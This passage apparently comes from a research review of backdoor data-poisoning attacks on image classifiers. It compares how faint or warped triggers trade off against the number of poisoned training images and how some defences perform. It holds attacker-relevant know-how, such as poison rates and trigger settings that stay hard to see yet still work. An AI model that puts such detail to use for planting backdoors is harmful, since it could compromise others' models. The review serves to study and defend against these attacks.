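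Other studies found that networks learn patches quickly. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, BadNets was among the nine attacks for which the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead tracked the mutual information between the input image and the network's last hidden layer, which is how much one reveals about the other. With a patch on 10% of each CIFAR-10 class, the network learned the trigger early in training. The paper also reports that the conspicuous patch disturbed the network's usual course of learning less than many invisible triggers did. A trigger's visibility therefore doesn't reliably predict how a network will learn it, at least across different families of triggers.

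Augmentation can't explain every slow trigger, either. Alex and colleagues switched it off on CIFAR-10 and tracked the loss for seven attacks. The network still learned some triggers faster than clean images and others more slowly. Images overlaid with random noise at 7.5% opacity were substantially harder to learn than clean images at a low poison rate, but easier at a high enough rate. Yet 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the dataset, were enough for a 99.99% success rate in a fully trained network.

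Learning speed and the number of poisoned images needed can therefore lead to different conclusions about how easy a trigger is to learn. A network may fit poisoned images slowly and still end up with a reliable backdoor from a few hundred of them. A loss that falls quickly with 5,000 poisoned images is no evidence that the same trigger would work with 50.

### Giving poisoned data more weight

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measure ease of learning without following training over time. They ask how sharply a finished model changes as the poisoned data count for more. The model minimises

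L(clean data) + β · L(poisoned data) + λ · (penalty on large weights),

where L is the loss. At β = 0 the model ignores the poisoned data, and at β = 1 it gives them full weight. The backdoor learning curve plots the model's loss on triggered test images against β. If the curve drops steeply near β = 0, a little attention to the poisoned data is enough to create the backdoor.

Cinà and colleagues summarise the curve by its slope at β = 0, which they rescale to lie between −1 and 1 with the formula θ = −arctan(dL/dβ) / 90°, where L is the loss on triggered test images and the arctangent is in degrees. A value near 0 means the poisoned data have almost no effect, and a value near 1 means the loss drops very steeply.

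The first experiments tested simple classifiers on two-class problems with 1,500 training images each, such as handwritten 7s and 1s, or airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. Enlarging a patch from 3×3 to 6×6 pixels on the digits, and from 8×8 to 16×16 on the CIFAR-10 images, made the curves steeper. On larger photographs, raising the intensity of a patterned overlay from 10, which is almost imperceptible, to 75 had the same effect. For both kinds of trigger, the more visible version was therefore easier to learn. Raising the poisoned share of the training data from 1% to 10% or 20% also made the curves steeper.

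Model complexity also mattered. A large λ keeps the weights small and the classifier simple, and such classifiers learned backdoors slowly. At some settings, the classifier was accurate on clean images but the backdoor mostly failed. There were fewer such settings when the trigger was larger or more visible. Whether a trigger is too faint to learn therefore depends partly on the model the victim trains.

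Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, on photographs in ten classes. The target for each class was the next class in the list. In the table, the success rate is the share of triggered test images that the network assigned to their target class, and the slope is estimated by raising β from 0 to 0.01.

| Network | Poisoned share of training data | Epochs | Slope θ | Success rate | Clean accuracy |
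|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 10 | 0.9955 | 41.6% | 95.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 50 | 0.9986 | 52.6% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 10 | 0.9955 | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 50 | 0.9987 | 88.9% | 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 10 | 0.9965 | 72.0% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 50 | 0.9992 | 80.7% | 98.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 10 | 0.9966 | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 50 | 0.9992 | 95.1% | 98.9% |

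The slope is much less informative for these networks than for the simple classifiers. All eight values are close to 1, partly because the rescaling turns an unscaled slope of about −140 into 0.9955 and one of about −800 into 0.9992. The two ResNet-18 networks trained for 10 epochs have the same slope to four decimal places, but one backdoor worked 41.6% of the time and the other 88.0%. The slope shows how quickly the loss on triggered images starts to fall, while the success rate depends on how far it eventually falls.

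Poisoning more examples seems to raise the success rate much more than training longer. For a ResNet-18 trained for 10 epochs with 5% of the data poisoned, training five times as long raised the success rate by 11 percentage points, while poisoning three times as many images raised it by 46. Both networks were pretrained, though, and longer training might help more in a network trained from scratch.

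## Evidence from faint patches and overlays

The most direct way to test the trade-off is to make one trigger fainter and change as little else as possible. Turner and colleagues did this with their 3×3 corner pattern on CIFAR-10, using "dog" as the target class. They faded the pattern by lightening the photograph's pixels where the pattern is white and darkening them where it is black, so that the photograph still showed through. The amplitude is the fixed amount by which they shifted each pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so an amplitude of 255 gives the full pattern, and an amplitude of 16 shifts each of the nine pixels by about 6% of the range.

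The experiment tested trigger patterns at amplitudes of 16, 32, 64 and 255. With 75 poisoned images (1.5% of the class), fading the pattern made the attack fail. With 300 (6% of the class), the attack worked even at the lowest amplitude. At 300 images, each doubling of the amplitude from 16 to 64 added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, which then stayed about level up to 255. The attacker therefore needed between one and four times as many images when the pattern was faded. This range can't be narrowed because the experiment tested no number of images between 75 and 300.

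These counts don't apply to ordinary poisoning, because Turner and colleagues had made the dog photographs harder to classify. With unaltered photographs and correct labels, even the full-contrast pattern mostly failed, so a faint one would presumably need far more than 300 images. They report no results for a faded pattern in the attack that changes labels. They ran the label-consistent attack on all ten classes at amplitudes of 16 and 32, with the pattern in all four corners, and the more visible version again did better, so the result is not specific to dogs.

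### Sweeps in BackdoorBench

Wu and colleagues varied the strength of several triggers on CIFAR-10, including the one from Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack. They set that trigger's amplitude between 0.1 and 1, and its success rate fell significantly when the amplitude was below 0.2. If 1 stands for full contrast, 0.2 is a shift of 51 levels, which is within the 32 to 64 range where Turner and colleagues saw success change quickly. This agreement is more convincing because the two experiments used different networks and code.

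Wu and colleagues tested blended triggers at opacities of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in both training and test images. At a poison rate of 5%, they place the threshold for training opacity at about 0.05. Networks trained above that threshold responded readily to strong overlays at test time, but weaker overlays were less likely to activate the backdoor. The SIG attack, which uses faint stripes, also had a threshold. Raising the poison rate generally made networks respond to a wider range of trigger strengths.

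The other sweeps also suggest that stronger triggers succeed more often. BppAttack, which coarsens an image's colours, succeeded more often as Wu and colleagues cut the number of bits per colour from 7 to 3, making the coarsening more visible. SIG and Input-Aware each have two settings that affect trigger strength. Their effects on success roughly added up, so an attacker could weaken one setting and compensate with the other.

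When a sweep fades the trigger in both the training and the test images, the success rate may be low either because the network failed to learn the faint trigger or because it learned the trigger but responds too weakly to the faint version in the test. Only the first explanation bears on ease of learning. The original study of blended triggers helps to separate the two.

### Faint overlays on faces

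Chen and colleagues trained DeepID, a face-recognition network, on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They laid either a Hello Kitty cartoon or random coloured noise over other face images, labelled all of these as one person, and added between 115 and 1,154 of them to the training data. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave that person a probability above 85%, a stricter test than in most later work.

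The table gives the success rates for the noise pattern. The first two result columns use the same opacity in training and testing, and the last two use a clearly stronger overlay in testing.

| Poisoned images | Trained and tested at 10% | Trained and tested at 20% | Trained at 10%, tested at 50% | Trained at 20%, tested at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 3.4% | 53.7% | 68.9% | 97.4% |
| 230 | 8.7% | 74.7% | 96.7% | 99.9% |
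| 577 | 28.0% | 75.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 1,154 | 44.9% | 93.2% | 100% | 100% |

The networks learned the 10% overlay much better than the first column suggests. In the first two columns, 1,154 images with the 10% overlay did worse than 115 with the 20% overlay, but most of that gap disappears when the test overlay is strong. The remaining trade-off is moderate. At a test opacity of 50%, 230 images with the 10% overlay did about as well as 115 with the 20% overlay, so the attacker needed about twice as many images when the opacity was halved. With 577 images or more, the fainter overlay was no less effective.

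In one comparison, the fainter trigger was not consistently harder to learn. Chen and colleagues trained with the cartoon overlay at 2% and 5% opacity. When they tested at 20% opacity, the 2% version did better with 115 images (83.0% against 75.4%) and worse with 230 (91.8% against 95.7%). These figures don't appear to come from repeated training runs, so chance may explain differences of this size, but a large penalty for the 2% overlay would have been visible.

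The 115 poisoned images are only about 0.02% of the whole dataset, but they could easily make up a fifth or more of the target person's images, since 600,000 images of 1,283 people is about 470 per person. Chen and colleagues drew 90 images per person in each epoch to balance the classes. If they drew the poisoned images from the same pool, the network would have seen around 18 of them per epoch with 115 in the data, and about 64 with 1,154. The network would then have seen poisoned images less than four times as often, even with ten times as many in the data.

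The pattern that was easier for people to see also seems to have been easier for the network to learn. At 20% opacity, the cartoon is clearly visible as a watermark, while the noise is still hard to notice. With 115 poisoned images and a test opacity of 20%, the cartoon reached an attack success rate of 83.0% after training at 2% opacity, while the noise reached 38.5% after training at 10%. An attacker who switches from the cartoon to noise can therefore use a higher opacity without being noticed, but also needs a higher opacity for the network to learn the pattern. Chen and colleagues didn't measure visibility, so it is unclear which pattern is the better choice overall.

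Overlays with the same opacity can differ in visibility, as Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) also found in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*. They looked for the highest opacity at which each overlay was not yet completely apparent, and chose 0.1 for grey stripes and 0.5 for a pattern built from directions in which the photographs vary little. With 10% of the target class poisoned, the stripes were among the most effective triggers on CIFAR-10, but the other overlay was not, even though it was five times as opaque. Overlays that the researchers judged about equally visible can thus differ in how easily networks learn them.

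### Faded glasses

Chen and colleagues' experiment with pictures of glasses is a cleaner test because only the training images differed, while the test images always showed the glasses at full opacity. With opaque, medium-sized glasses in the training images, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate of around 90% for both purple sunglasses and black-framed reading glasses.

Chen and colleagues then reduced the opacity of the glasses in the training images to 20%, which makes them hard to see. The sunglasses still exceeded 90% success with only 57 images. The black frames reached just 22.1% with 115 images, although every pattern tested exceeded 90% with 577. Fading the black frames therefore raised the number of images needed from about 57 to between 115 and 577. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. A large trigger can apparently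 lose most of its opacity before the attacker needs extra images.

The number of extra images a faint trigger needs also depends on the network. Chen and colleagues repeated the attack on VGG-Face, which others had already trained on clean face images, and retrained only its last layer. Opaque sunglasses needed 230 images to reach 93.1%. Faded ones reached 85.4% with 577 images and 95.1% with 1,154, so fading the sunglasses, which had required no extra images on DeepID, required roughly five times as many here. A plausible reason is that the earlier layers could not adapt to pick out a faint shape. This would fit Seddik and Seddik's theoretical prediction that networks whose internal features adapt during training can learn weaker triggers.

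The overlays complicate that explanation. The cartoon was harder to learn on VGG-Face than on DeepID. At 5% opacity in training and 20% in testing, VGG-Face needed 1,154 images to reach a 92.7% success rate, whereas DeepID reached 95.7% with 230. But the noise pattern was much easier to learn on VGG-Face, where 11 images gave a 99.9% success rate at 20% opacity in training and 50% in testing. The frozen layers presumably happened to respond strongly to that noise. Fixed features can therefore make a hard-to-see trigger harder or easier to learn, depending on the pattern.

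### A noise patch in a driving game

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* compares two 3×3 patches, a conspicuous one in solid red and a subtler one made of a fixed pattern of random noise centred on grey. The programs learned to drive in a simple racing game by imitating recorded play. The attacker put a patch in the top-left corner of some frames in which the recorded driver accelerated, and left the recorded actions unchanged. The attack succeeds if the patch makes the program accelerate.

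With 5% of the acceleration frames poisoned, the program accelerated on 96.5% of frames with the red patch and 80.4% of frames with the noise patch. It also accelerated on 30.8% of frames with no patch, because accelerating is often the right thing to do. If the patch matters only on the remaining 69.2%, the red patch changed the program's action on about 95% of those frames and the noise patch on about 72%, a gap of about 23 percentage points rather than 16.

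The noise patch also gave near-perfect control once 20–25% of the acceleration frames carried it, four to five times the rate the red patch needed. A third patch, which brightened the pixels beneath it by 40 levels, needed about as many frames as the noise patch. The paper concludes that the trade-off exists but is "not as significant as expected". However, it assumes the noise patch is harder to spot and didn't test this on people.

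Enlarging the patches helped much less. When the researchers varied the width from 1 pixel to the full 96 at the 5% rate, control stopped improving at about 5×5 pixels, or 0.3% of the frame. At a 20% rate, control levelled off at widths of 5 to 10 pixels for both patches.

The two patches levelled off for different reasons. The red patch already gave about 96% control at 3×3, so enlarging it could add almost nothing. The noise patch levelled off at a lower and more variable control rate. A larger noise patch is presumably easier to see, but at the 5% rate the extra size didn't make up for the low contrast, and only poisoning more frames did.

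### Threshold, steep range and plateau

These experiments suggest that a trigger hardly works until it reaches some strength, after which success rises quickly over a fairly narrow range and then levels off. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers*, give the clearest figures. Their label-consistent attack uses a neural network to generate a different trigger for each photograph, with a limit on how far any pixel value may change. They poisoned 5% of a ten-class dataset, or about half of the target class.

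| Largest change to a pixel value (out of 255) | Success on an unpoisoned network | Success on the poisoned network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.5% | 36.1% |
| 15 | 41.6% | 85.5% |
| 20 | 42.9% | 89.3% |
| 25 | 45.7% | 95.5% |
| 30 | 41.4% | 99.0% |

Raising the limit from 10 to 15 added 49 percentage points, while doubling it to 30 added only 14. Part of the first increase did not come from the backdoor, because Luo and colleagues designed their triggers to mislead unpoisoned networks too, and that effect also grew sharply between 10 and 15. After subtracting the unpoisoned figures, the gain from poisoning is 13 points at a limit of 10, 44 at 15 and 58 at 30, so it still rises steeply between 10 and 15 and more slowly after that.

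For a fixed number of poisoned images, strengthening the trigger gains an attacker little once the success rate has plateaued. But the plateau exists partly because success can't exceed 100%, and where it starts depends on the number of poisoned images. With 300 images, Turner and colleagues' pattern did about as well at an amplitude of 64 as at 255. With 75, the full-contrast pattern worked but the faded ones didn't. The driving study repeated its size sweep only at a higher poison rate, so its results don't rule out that a 20×20 red patch would work with fewer frames than a 5×5 one.

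Strengthening the training trigger can even reduce the attack's success if the test trigger stays the same. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, with a 2×2 corner trigger in 5% of the training images. With the test trigger held at one strength, the success rate, averaged over 25 runs, rose and then fell as the training trigger got stronger. Their explanation is that a very strong trigger makes the poisoned images so easy to classify that the network learns to give the trigger little weight, so a weaker version at test time has little effect.

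Chen and colleagues' noise overlay gave similar results. With 577 poisoned images and a test opacity of 10%, the attack success rate was 28.0% after training at 10% opacity and only 6.8% after training at 20%. Experiments that strengthen the trigger in training and testing together would not reveal this decline.

In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the training images don't contain the trigger patch. The attacker instead makes small changes to correctly labelled images so that the network represents them much like images with the patch. Raising the limit on those changes from 8 to 32 levels had little effect on the attack's success. A larger patch at test time and more poisoned images both helped. The best result came with 400 poisoned images alongside 800 clean ones. The larger patch may have helped partly by covering the object in the picture, which makes any classifier more likely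 to be wrong.

### Training time

Nearly all the evidence above concerns the number of poisoned examples, not the amount of training. Turner and colleagues trained every network for 100,000 steps, or 100 passes through CIFAR-10 at their batch size. Chen and colleagues trained DeepID for 450 epochs, and Luo and colleagues retrained an existing network for one epoch. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of triggers, varies the poison rate from 0.5% to 2% but keeps training at 20 epochs. Truong and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on held-out images had not improved for five epochs, so training time differed between their networks, but they did not set out to test its effect.

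None of these experiments tests whether a faint trigger that fails with a given number of images starts to work when the network is trained for longer. Two studies come closer to this test than the others. Wu and colleagues' loss curves cover several trigger strengths but don't show when the backdoor starts to work. Cinà and colleagues compared 10 and 50 epochs without varying the trigger's strength.

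There is some reason to doubt that further training would help faint triggers in the longer runs. Chen and colleagues stopped at 450 epochs because accuracy had stopped improving, and by then the network classified 99.94% of its training images correctly. A network that already fits nearly all of the poisoned images has little error left to reduce, so more epochs would change it only slowly. Where a faint trigger still failed, the network had probably fitted many of the poisoned images in some other way, such as by memorising them. Luo and colleagues, however, trained for only one epoch. Their weakest trigger might do considerably better after ten, in which case part of the threshold in their results would reflect short training.

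## Evidence from warped and sample-specific triggers

A faded patch or overlay adds the same pattern to every poisoned image. WaNet's warp and SSBA's encoded noise are also hard to see, but they change the pixels of each image differently. If networks need more examples to learn these triggers, this could be because the changes are small or because no single pattern recurs. Published comparisons show a large gap between these triggers and a visible patch, but part of it comes from experimental choices unrelated to visibility.

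### What the network has to detect

WaNet assigns a small random shift to each control point in a coarse k × k grid. It then interpolates between the points to give every pixel a shift that varies smoothly across the image. A strength setting, s, scales all the shifts.

The effect on a pixel depends on the picture. If d(p) is the shift at position p, the warped image takes its value there from the nearby position p + d(p):

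x(p + d(p)) ≈ x(p) + d(p) · ∇x(p),

where x is the original image and ∇x(p) describes how quickly, and in which direction, brightness changes around p. In a clear sky the brightness hardly changes, so the warp does almost nothing. At the edge of a dark roof against a light sky, a given shift might brighten a pixel. If the roof were light and the sky dark, the same shift would darken it.

A warp is hard for a simple classifier to learn because the changes it makes to pixel values have no consistent sign and should roughly cancel over many different photographs. An overlay contributes the same values to every poisoned image, so a linear classifier can learn weights that match the pattern. A deep network can still detect a warp by comparing neighbouring pixels, for example by responding to edges that bend a certain way in one part of the image, but it has to distinguish those bends from the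 natural shapes of frogs and automobiles.

Warping also blurs the image slightly, because shifting a pixel by a fraction of its width usually means averaging neighbouring values. A network could learn to label slightly blurred images "bird" without learning the shape of the warp. This blur may be among the pixel-level artefacts that led Nguyen and Tran to add cover samples, which have a different warp but keep their correct labels. Cover samples have much the same blur, so blur alone no longer predicts the target class.

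SSBA's noise varies with the photograph but always hides the same string, and Li and colleagues describe the backdoor as a learned link between that string and the target label. An encoder network hides the string using steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside images. Steganographic systems of this kind normally include a decoder, a second network that reads the string back out, so one network can recognise the string in many different images. The victim's classifier has to learn an equivalent way to recognise it from the labels alone.

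### Success rates at the same poison rate

In *SoK*, Abad and colleagues compared SSBA and WaNet with a BadNets patch. All three attacks changed labels. They used transfer learning, adapting networks already trained on a large collection of photographs. In three of the four networks, they retrained only the last layer and the layers that normalise the network's internal values.

Abad and colleagues tested poison rates of up to 2% of the dataset. At 2%, the patch reached a 99% success rate, SSBA at most 90% and WaNet at most 59%. At 0.5%, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet 12%. WaNet probably created no working backdoor at 0.5%, because the success rates appear to include triggered images that already belong to the target class, in which case a ten-class network with no backdoor would score about 10%.

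The comparison favours the patch because Abad and colleagues tried patches in three sizes, five positions and up to three colours, but varied only the poison rate for SSBA and WaNet. Many of the patches failed, so the 99% figure describes a well-chosen one. On CIFAR-10, a black or white patch in the middle of the image worked only about 10% of the time on most networks unless its width was 8% of the image's width. With 1% of the dataset poisoned, widening a black corner patch from 6% to 8% raised the success rate on one network from 40% to over 90%.

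Transfer learning may also make the subtle triggers harder to learn, as it apparently did with the faded sunglasses on VGG-Face, because frozen layers that don't respond to slight bends and faint noise can't adapt to detect them. Freezing layers can stop a patch from working too. On AlexNet, an older network, the patch's success rate was close to zero when only the last layer was trained. Abad and colleagues conclude that backdoors are easier to create when the victim trains the whole network from scratch.

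In *IBD-PSC*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10. They tested a 3×3 patch, WaNet with its default settings, and BATT, whose trigger rotates the whole image by 16 degrees.

| Share of dataset poisoned | Poisoned images | Patch | Rotation | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 250 | 100% | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 500 | 100% | 99.3% | 28.6% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 100% | 99.9% | 96.8% |
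| 4% | 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 97.2% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

WaNet's success rate rises abruptly between 500 and 1,000 poisoned images, much as success rates did when researchers strengthened a fixed pattern. With fewer than 500, the warp hardly works, although 250 are more than enough for the patch. In 2026, Tajalli and colleagues measured a similar success rate of 95.3% for the warp with 1,000 images, so the result at this 2% poison rate doesn't depend on one laboratory's code. That result is also far above the 59% that Abad and colleagues found at the same rate. Transfer learning probably explains much of the difference, though they also enlarged the images to 128×128 pixels.

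The gap was wider when Hou and colleagues repeated the test on larger images, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs in 200 classes. With 2% of the dataset poisoned, the patch succeeded 95.5% of the time and WaNet 0.4%. WaNet reached 18.2% at a poison rate of 4%, 78.6% at 6% and 96.7% at 10%. Each class has only 500 genuine images, so poisoning 10% of the dataset puts 20 poisoned images in the target class for every genuine one, and anyone who inspected that class would see mostly wrong labels, however subtle the warp.

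How well a trigger works also depends on the type of network. BackdoorBench found that SSBA, WaNet and the colour-coarsening BppAttack generally did worse on VGG19 than on networks with residual connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged. The patch was especially effective on VGG19, and Abad and colleagues also found VGG19 the most vulnerable to patches in most cases. BackdoorBench suggests that residual connections may strengthen the backdoor's signal as it passes through the network. A comparison on VGG19 alone would therefore exaggerate how much harder the subtle triggers are to learn.

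### The poison rates that evaluators choose

Researchers testing a defence need attacks that work, so the poison rates they choose are indirect evidence of how many poisoned examples each trigger needs. In *BaDExpert*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and set the poison rate separately for each attack.

| Trigger | Share of dataset poisoned | Poisoned images | Success rate |
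|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.3% | 150 | 100% |
| Blended cartoon, 20% opacity | 0.3% | 150 | 91.9% |
| Input-Aware | 0.3% | 150 | 99.1% |
| SIG stripes, labels unchanged | 2% | 1,000 | 82.7% |
| SSBA | 2% | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| WaNet | 5%, plus 10% cover samples | 2,500, plus 5,000 cover samples | 93.7% |

Xie and colleagues say they chose 2% for SSBA to get a "stably considerable" success rate, which implies that lower rates were less reliable. This agrees with SSBA's weak results at 0.5% in *SoK*. At 2% for SSBA and 0.3% for the patch, SSBA would need about seven times as many poisoned images. The true ratio could be smaller, since Xie and colleagues don't report results for SSBA between 0.3% and 2%, or larger, since the patch might have worked with fewer than 150 images.

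WaNet's recommended poisoning rate of 5% may be higher than the attack needs, since Hou and colleagues' results suggest that 1,000 images would have been enough. The 5% rate also excludes the cover samples. With those included, 7,500 images, or 15% of the dataset, were warped, and an inspector could come across any of them. Most had correct labels, however, so they would be much harder to notice than the 2,500 poisoned images.

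### Cover samples and the shape of the warp

Nguyen and Tran assumed that WaNet's attacker controls training. But in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) point out that the attack's code changes only the training data, not the loss, schedule or network, so they reimplemented it as a data-poisoning attack. On CIFAR-10, the default warp succeeded 98.6% of the time with 5% of the dataset poisoned, even with cover samples.

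The default settings failed on a dataset of larger images, 38,939 photographs from 30 ImageNet classes. Huang and colleagues then searched for settings that worked. With the best warp they found and about 1,950 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 96.2% of the time without cover samples and 31.7% of the time with them. Cover samples therefore cut the success rate by two thirds without changing how visible the warp was.

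This result complicates every comparison between WaNet and a patch attack, because the patch attack has no cover samples. A fair comparison would add some, such as photographs with a different patch and the correct label. Otherwise, the comparison includes the extra examples that WaNet needs to make the network selective. That number could be small on CIFAR-10, where WaNet works well at 5% with cover samples, but WaNet was not measured in any of these experiments on CIFAR-10 at 0.5% or 1% without them.

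Huang and colleagues also varied the warp itself on the ImageNet photographs, without cover samples.

| Control points per side, k (at s = 1) | Success rate | Strength, s (at k = 224) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 0.4 | 80.1% |
| 32 | 15.0% | 0.6 | 92.2% |
| 128 | 91.7% | 0.8 | 94.2% |
| 224 | 96.2% | 1 | 96.2% |

The number of control points mattered most. With four per side on a 224-pixel image, the shift varies so gradually that neighbouring pixels move almost together. Each small part of the image then looks much as if it had been moved slightly, and object-recognition networks are usually fairly insensitive to that. With 224 per side, each pixel has its own control point, and neighbours can move in different directions. This disturbs the image's fine texture, which is easier for a network to detect. Wu and colleagues also found that this setting mattered most for WaNet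 on CIFAR-10. The attack's success rate became high only after the number of control points reached a certain level, and the other setting could make a difference only after that.

These results look like the claimed trade-off, at least among warping triggers. A smooth warp failed, a rougher one worked, and at a fixed roughness larger shifts worked better. However, Huang and colleagues didn't test how visible their warps were. In Nguyen and Tran's study, 38.6% of warped traffic signs passed as genuine, but WaNet's subtlety depends partly on its smoothness, so we can't infer much from that result about how visible a warp with a control point for every pixel would be.

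After Huang and colleagues adjusted the warp and removed the cover samples, the warped trigger did at least as well as the patch on large images. The table gives the triggers' success rates with 5% of the dataset poisoned.

| Dataset | Patch | Noise overlay, 10% opacity | Adjusted warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 90.5% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| VGGFace2, 30 people | 88.1% | 98.9% | 98.8% |

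On the ImageNet photographs, the patch was a 32×32 Apple logo, which is much easier to see than a faint noise overlay. Its lower success rate shows that a visible trigger isn't always the most effective one at a given poison rate. This result doesn't show that the warp needs fewer poisoned images, because Huang and colleagues didn't test how far the poison rate could fall before one of the attacks failed. They also searched for good warp settings but report no similar search for the patch.

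### Separating invisibility from variation

SSBA's trigger is both invisible and sample-specific. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023) treats these as separate properties, so comparing SSBA with a patch trigger changes two things at once. Triggers with only one of these properties help show which one makes learning harder.

In Xie and colleagues' tests with 150 poisoned images, Input-Aware triggers, which vary from image to image but are easy to see, did slightly worse than the patch and better than the blended cartoon. Variation alone doesn't seem to greatly increase the number of poisoned examples an attack needs. The result is not conclusive, because in the original attack the attacker trains the network that generates the triggers together with the classifier, which may make the triggers unusually easy to learn.

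The rotation trigger is useful because it involves no such optimisation. Like a warp, a rotation changes the pixels of each image differently, but it changes them much more. It reached 96.1% with 250 images, whereas WaNet reached 3.9%. A network can evidently learn a geometric change from few examples if the change is big enough. However, rotating a square image usually leaves empty corners. If the attacker doesn't fill them in, they form a fixed pattern, and the network may be learning the four corner patches rather than the rotation.

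Other triggers are hard to see but are the same in every image. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes one that hides a fixed pattern in the least significant bit of the pixel values, which changes each value by at most one level out of 255. The paper gives no poison rate that would allow a comparison with SSBA. The closest case is the random noise overlay at 7.5% opacity in Alex and colleagues' experiments, which reached 99.99% with 500 images. If that overlay is about as hard to see as SSBA's noise, the two needed broadly similar numbers of images, though none of these studies established SSBA's minimum.

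These cases suggest that making a trigger subtle raises the number of poisoned images needed more than varying it between images does. Visible triggers that vary work with 150 to 250 images, while subtle ones mostly need 500 or more, whether or not they vary. However, these results come from several laboratories with different training procedures, and they cover only one or two triggers of each kind. A cleaner experiment would compare ordinary SSBA with a version that adds the noise it produces for one photograph to every poisoned image. The size of the change would stay about the same, so any difference in the number of images needed would come from variation.

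### Whether SSBA's patterns share a component

SSBA's triggers may also vary less than the name suggests, because the same encoder embeds the same string in every poisoned image. If the encoder leaves a similar trace in each image, the network could learn that trace and ignore the image-specific parts of the trigger.

Such a trace may appear in the image's frequency content. A discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to pixel-by-pixel alternations, so an unusual amount of fine texture stands out even if its position varies between images. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (2022) reports an earlier observation that, after this transform, poisoned images from several attacks differ from clean images in a consistent way.

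Xie and colleagues tested existing defences, including a detector that judges each image by its frequency content. The detector reduced SSBA's attack success rate from 99.9% to 0.0% and Input-Aware's from 99.1% to 0.4%, but WaNet's only from 93.7% to 86.5%. SSBA images therefore share something that a detector can find without knowing the string, and WaNet's warp leaves much less of it. This doesn't prove that the backdoored network relies on the same cue.

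For each class, a defence called Neural Cleanse searches for a single fixed pattern that makes the backdoored network assign many different images to that class, and it treats an unusually small pattern as a sign of a backdoor. When Xie and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse and then trained each network to ignore the pattern it had found, the attack's success rate fell to 1.7% for SSBA and 6.7% for Input-Aware, but remained at 81.6% for WaNet. The results for SSBA and Input-Aware suggest that those networks had learned to respond to a fixed pattern, because a network that responded only to noise fitted to each photograph should have no such pattern.

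This suggests that a network trained on SSBA responds to some fixed pattern, but retraining alone could have removed the backdoor in Xie and colleagues' test. Abad and colleagues found that SSBA's success rate dropped sharply after a short period of ordinary retraining, without any search for a trigger. Abad and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse on four networks with SSBA backdoors. It flagged three, but it identified more than one target class, so the patterns it found may not have been close to the real trigger.

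Changing the string would be a better test. If test images encoded with a different string still activated the backdoor, the network would have learned the encoder's general trace. SSBA would then be similar to a faint fixed pattern, and its results would provide little evidence about whether variation makes a trigger hard to learn. If the backdoor didn't activate, the network would have learned something specific to the string.

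### Sharp and flat solutions

Wu and colleagues looked for another difference between fixed and varying triggers, in the shape of the loss around the trained network's weights. A solution is flat if the loss hardly rises when the weights change a little, and sharp if it rises steeply. They measured this with the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance r in the steepest direction raises the loss by about

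½ · λ · r²,

where λ is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. If λ is 176.2, the value Wu and colleagues found for WaNet on clean images, a move of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.88. That is enough to reduce the probability of the correct class from nearly 100% to about 41%.

In one experiment, a PreAct-ResNet18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poison rate, and the loss was measured separately for clean and poisoned images. For several fixed triggers, including the faint stripes of SIG, the loss was even flatter on poisoned images than on clean ones. For Input-Aware, SSBA and WaNet, the loss on poisoned images could be very sharp. Sharpness here seems to be related to the trigger's variation across images rather than its visibility, because Input-Aware triggers are easy to see but can have a sharp loss like SSBA and WaNet.

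The BadNets patch doesn't fit this pattern, because the loss on patched images was very sharp even though the patch is the same in every image. Wu and colleagues suggest that the patch strongly activates one path through the network, which would make the output very sensitive to the weights along that path.

The poison rates don't support the idea that a sharp solution means the trigger was hard to learn. The patch and Input-Aware both have sharp solutions, and both worked with 150 images in Xie and colleagues' tests. SIG has a flat solution and reached only 82.7% with 1,000 images, although its unchanged labels are a likely reason. Sharpness might help explain why retraining the network removes backdoors such as SSBA and WaNet so easily, since even small changes to the weights would raise the loss on triggered images. Wu and colleagues say that both the measurement of sharpness and its relation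 to a model's performance need more study.

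## Theories of how trigger strength trades against the number of poisoned examples

The experiments above compare a few trigger strengths on particular networks, so they rarely show how quickly the number of poisoned examples has to grow as a trigger gets weaker. A mathematical model can give a formula for this, but only for data and learners much simpler than photographs and deep networks. Seddik and Seddik derive two such formulas, one for a learner whose internal features stay fixed and one for a learner that adapts its features to the data.

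### Three clusters of data

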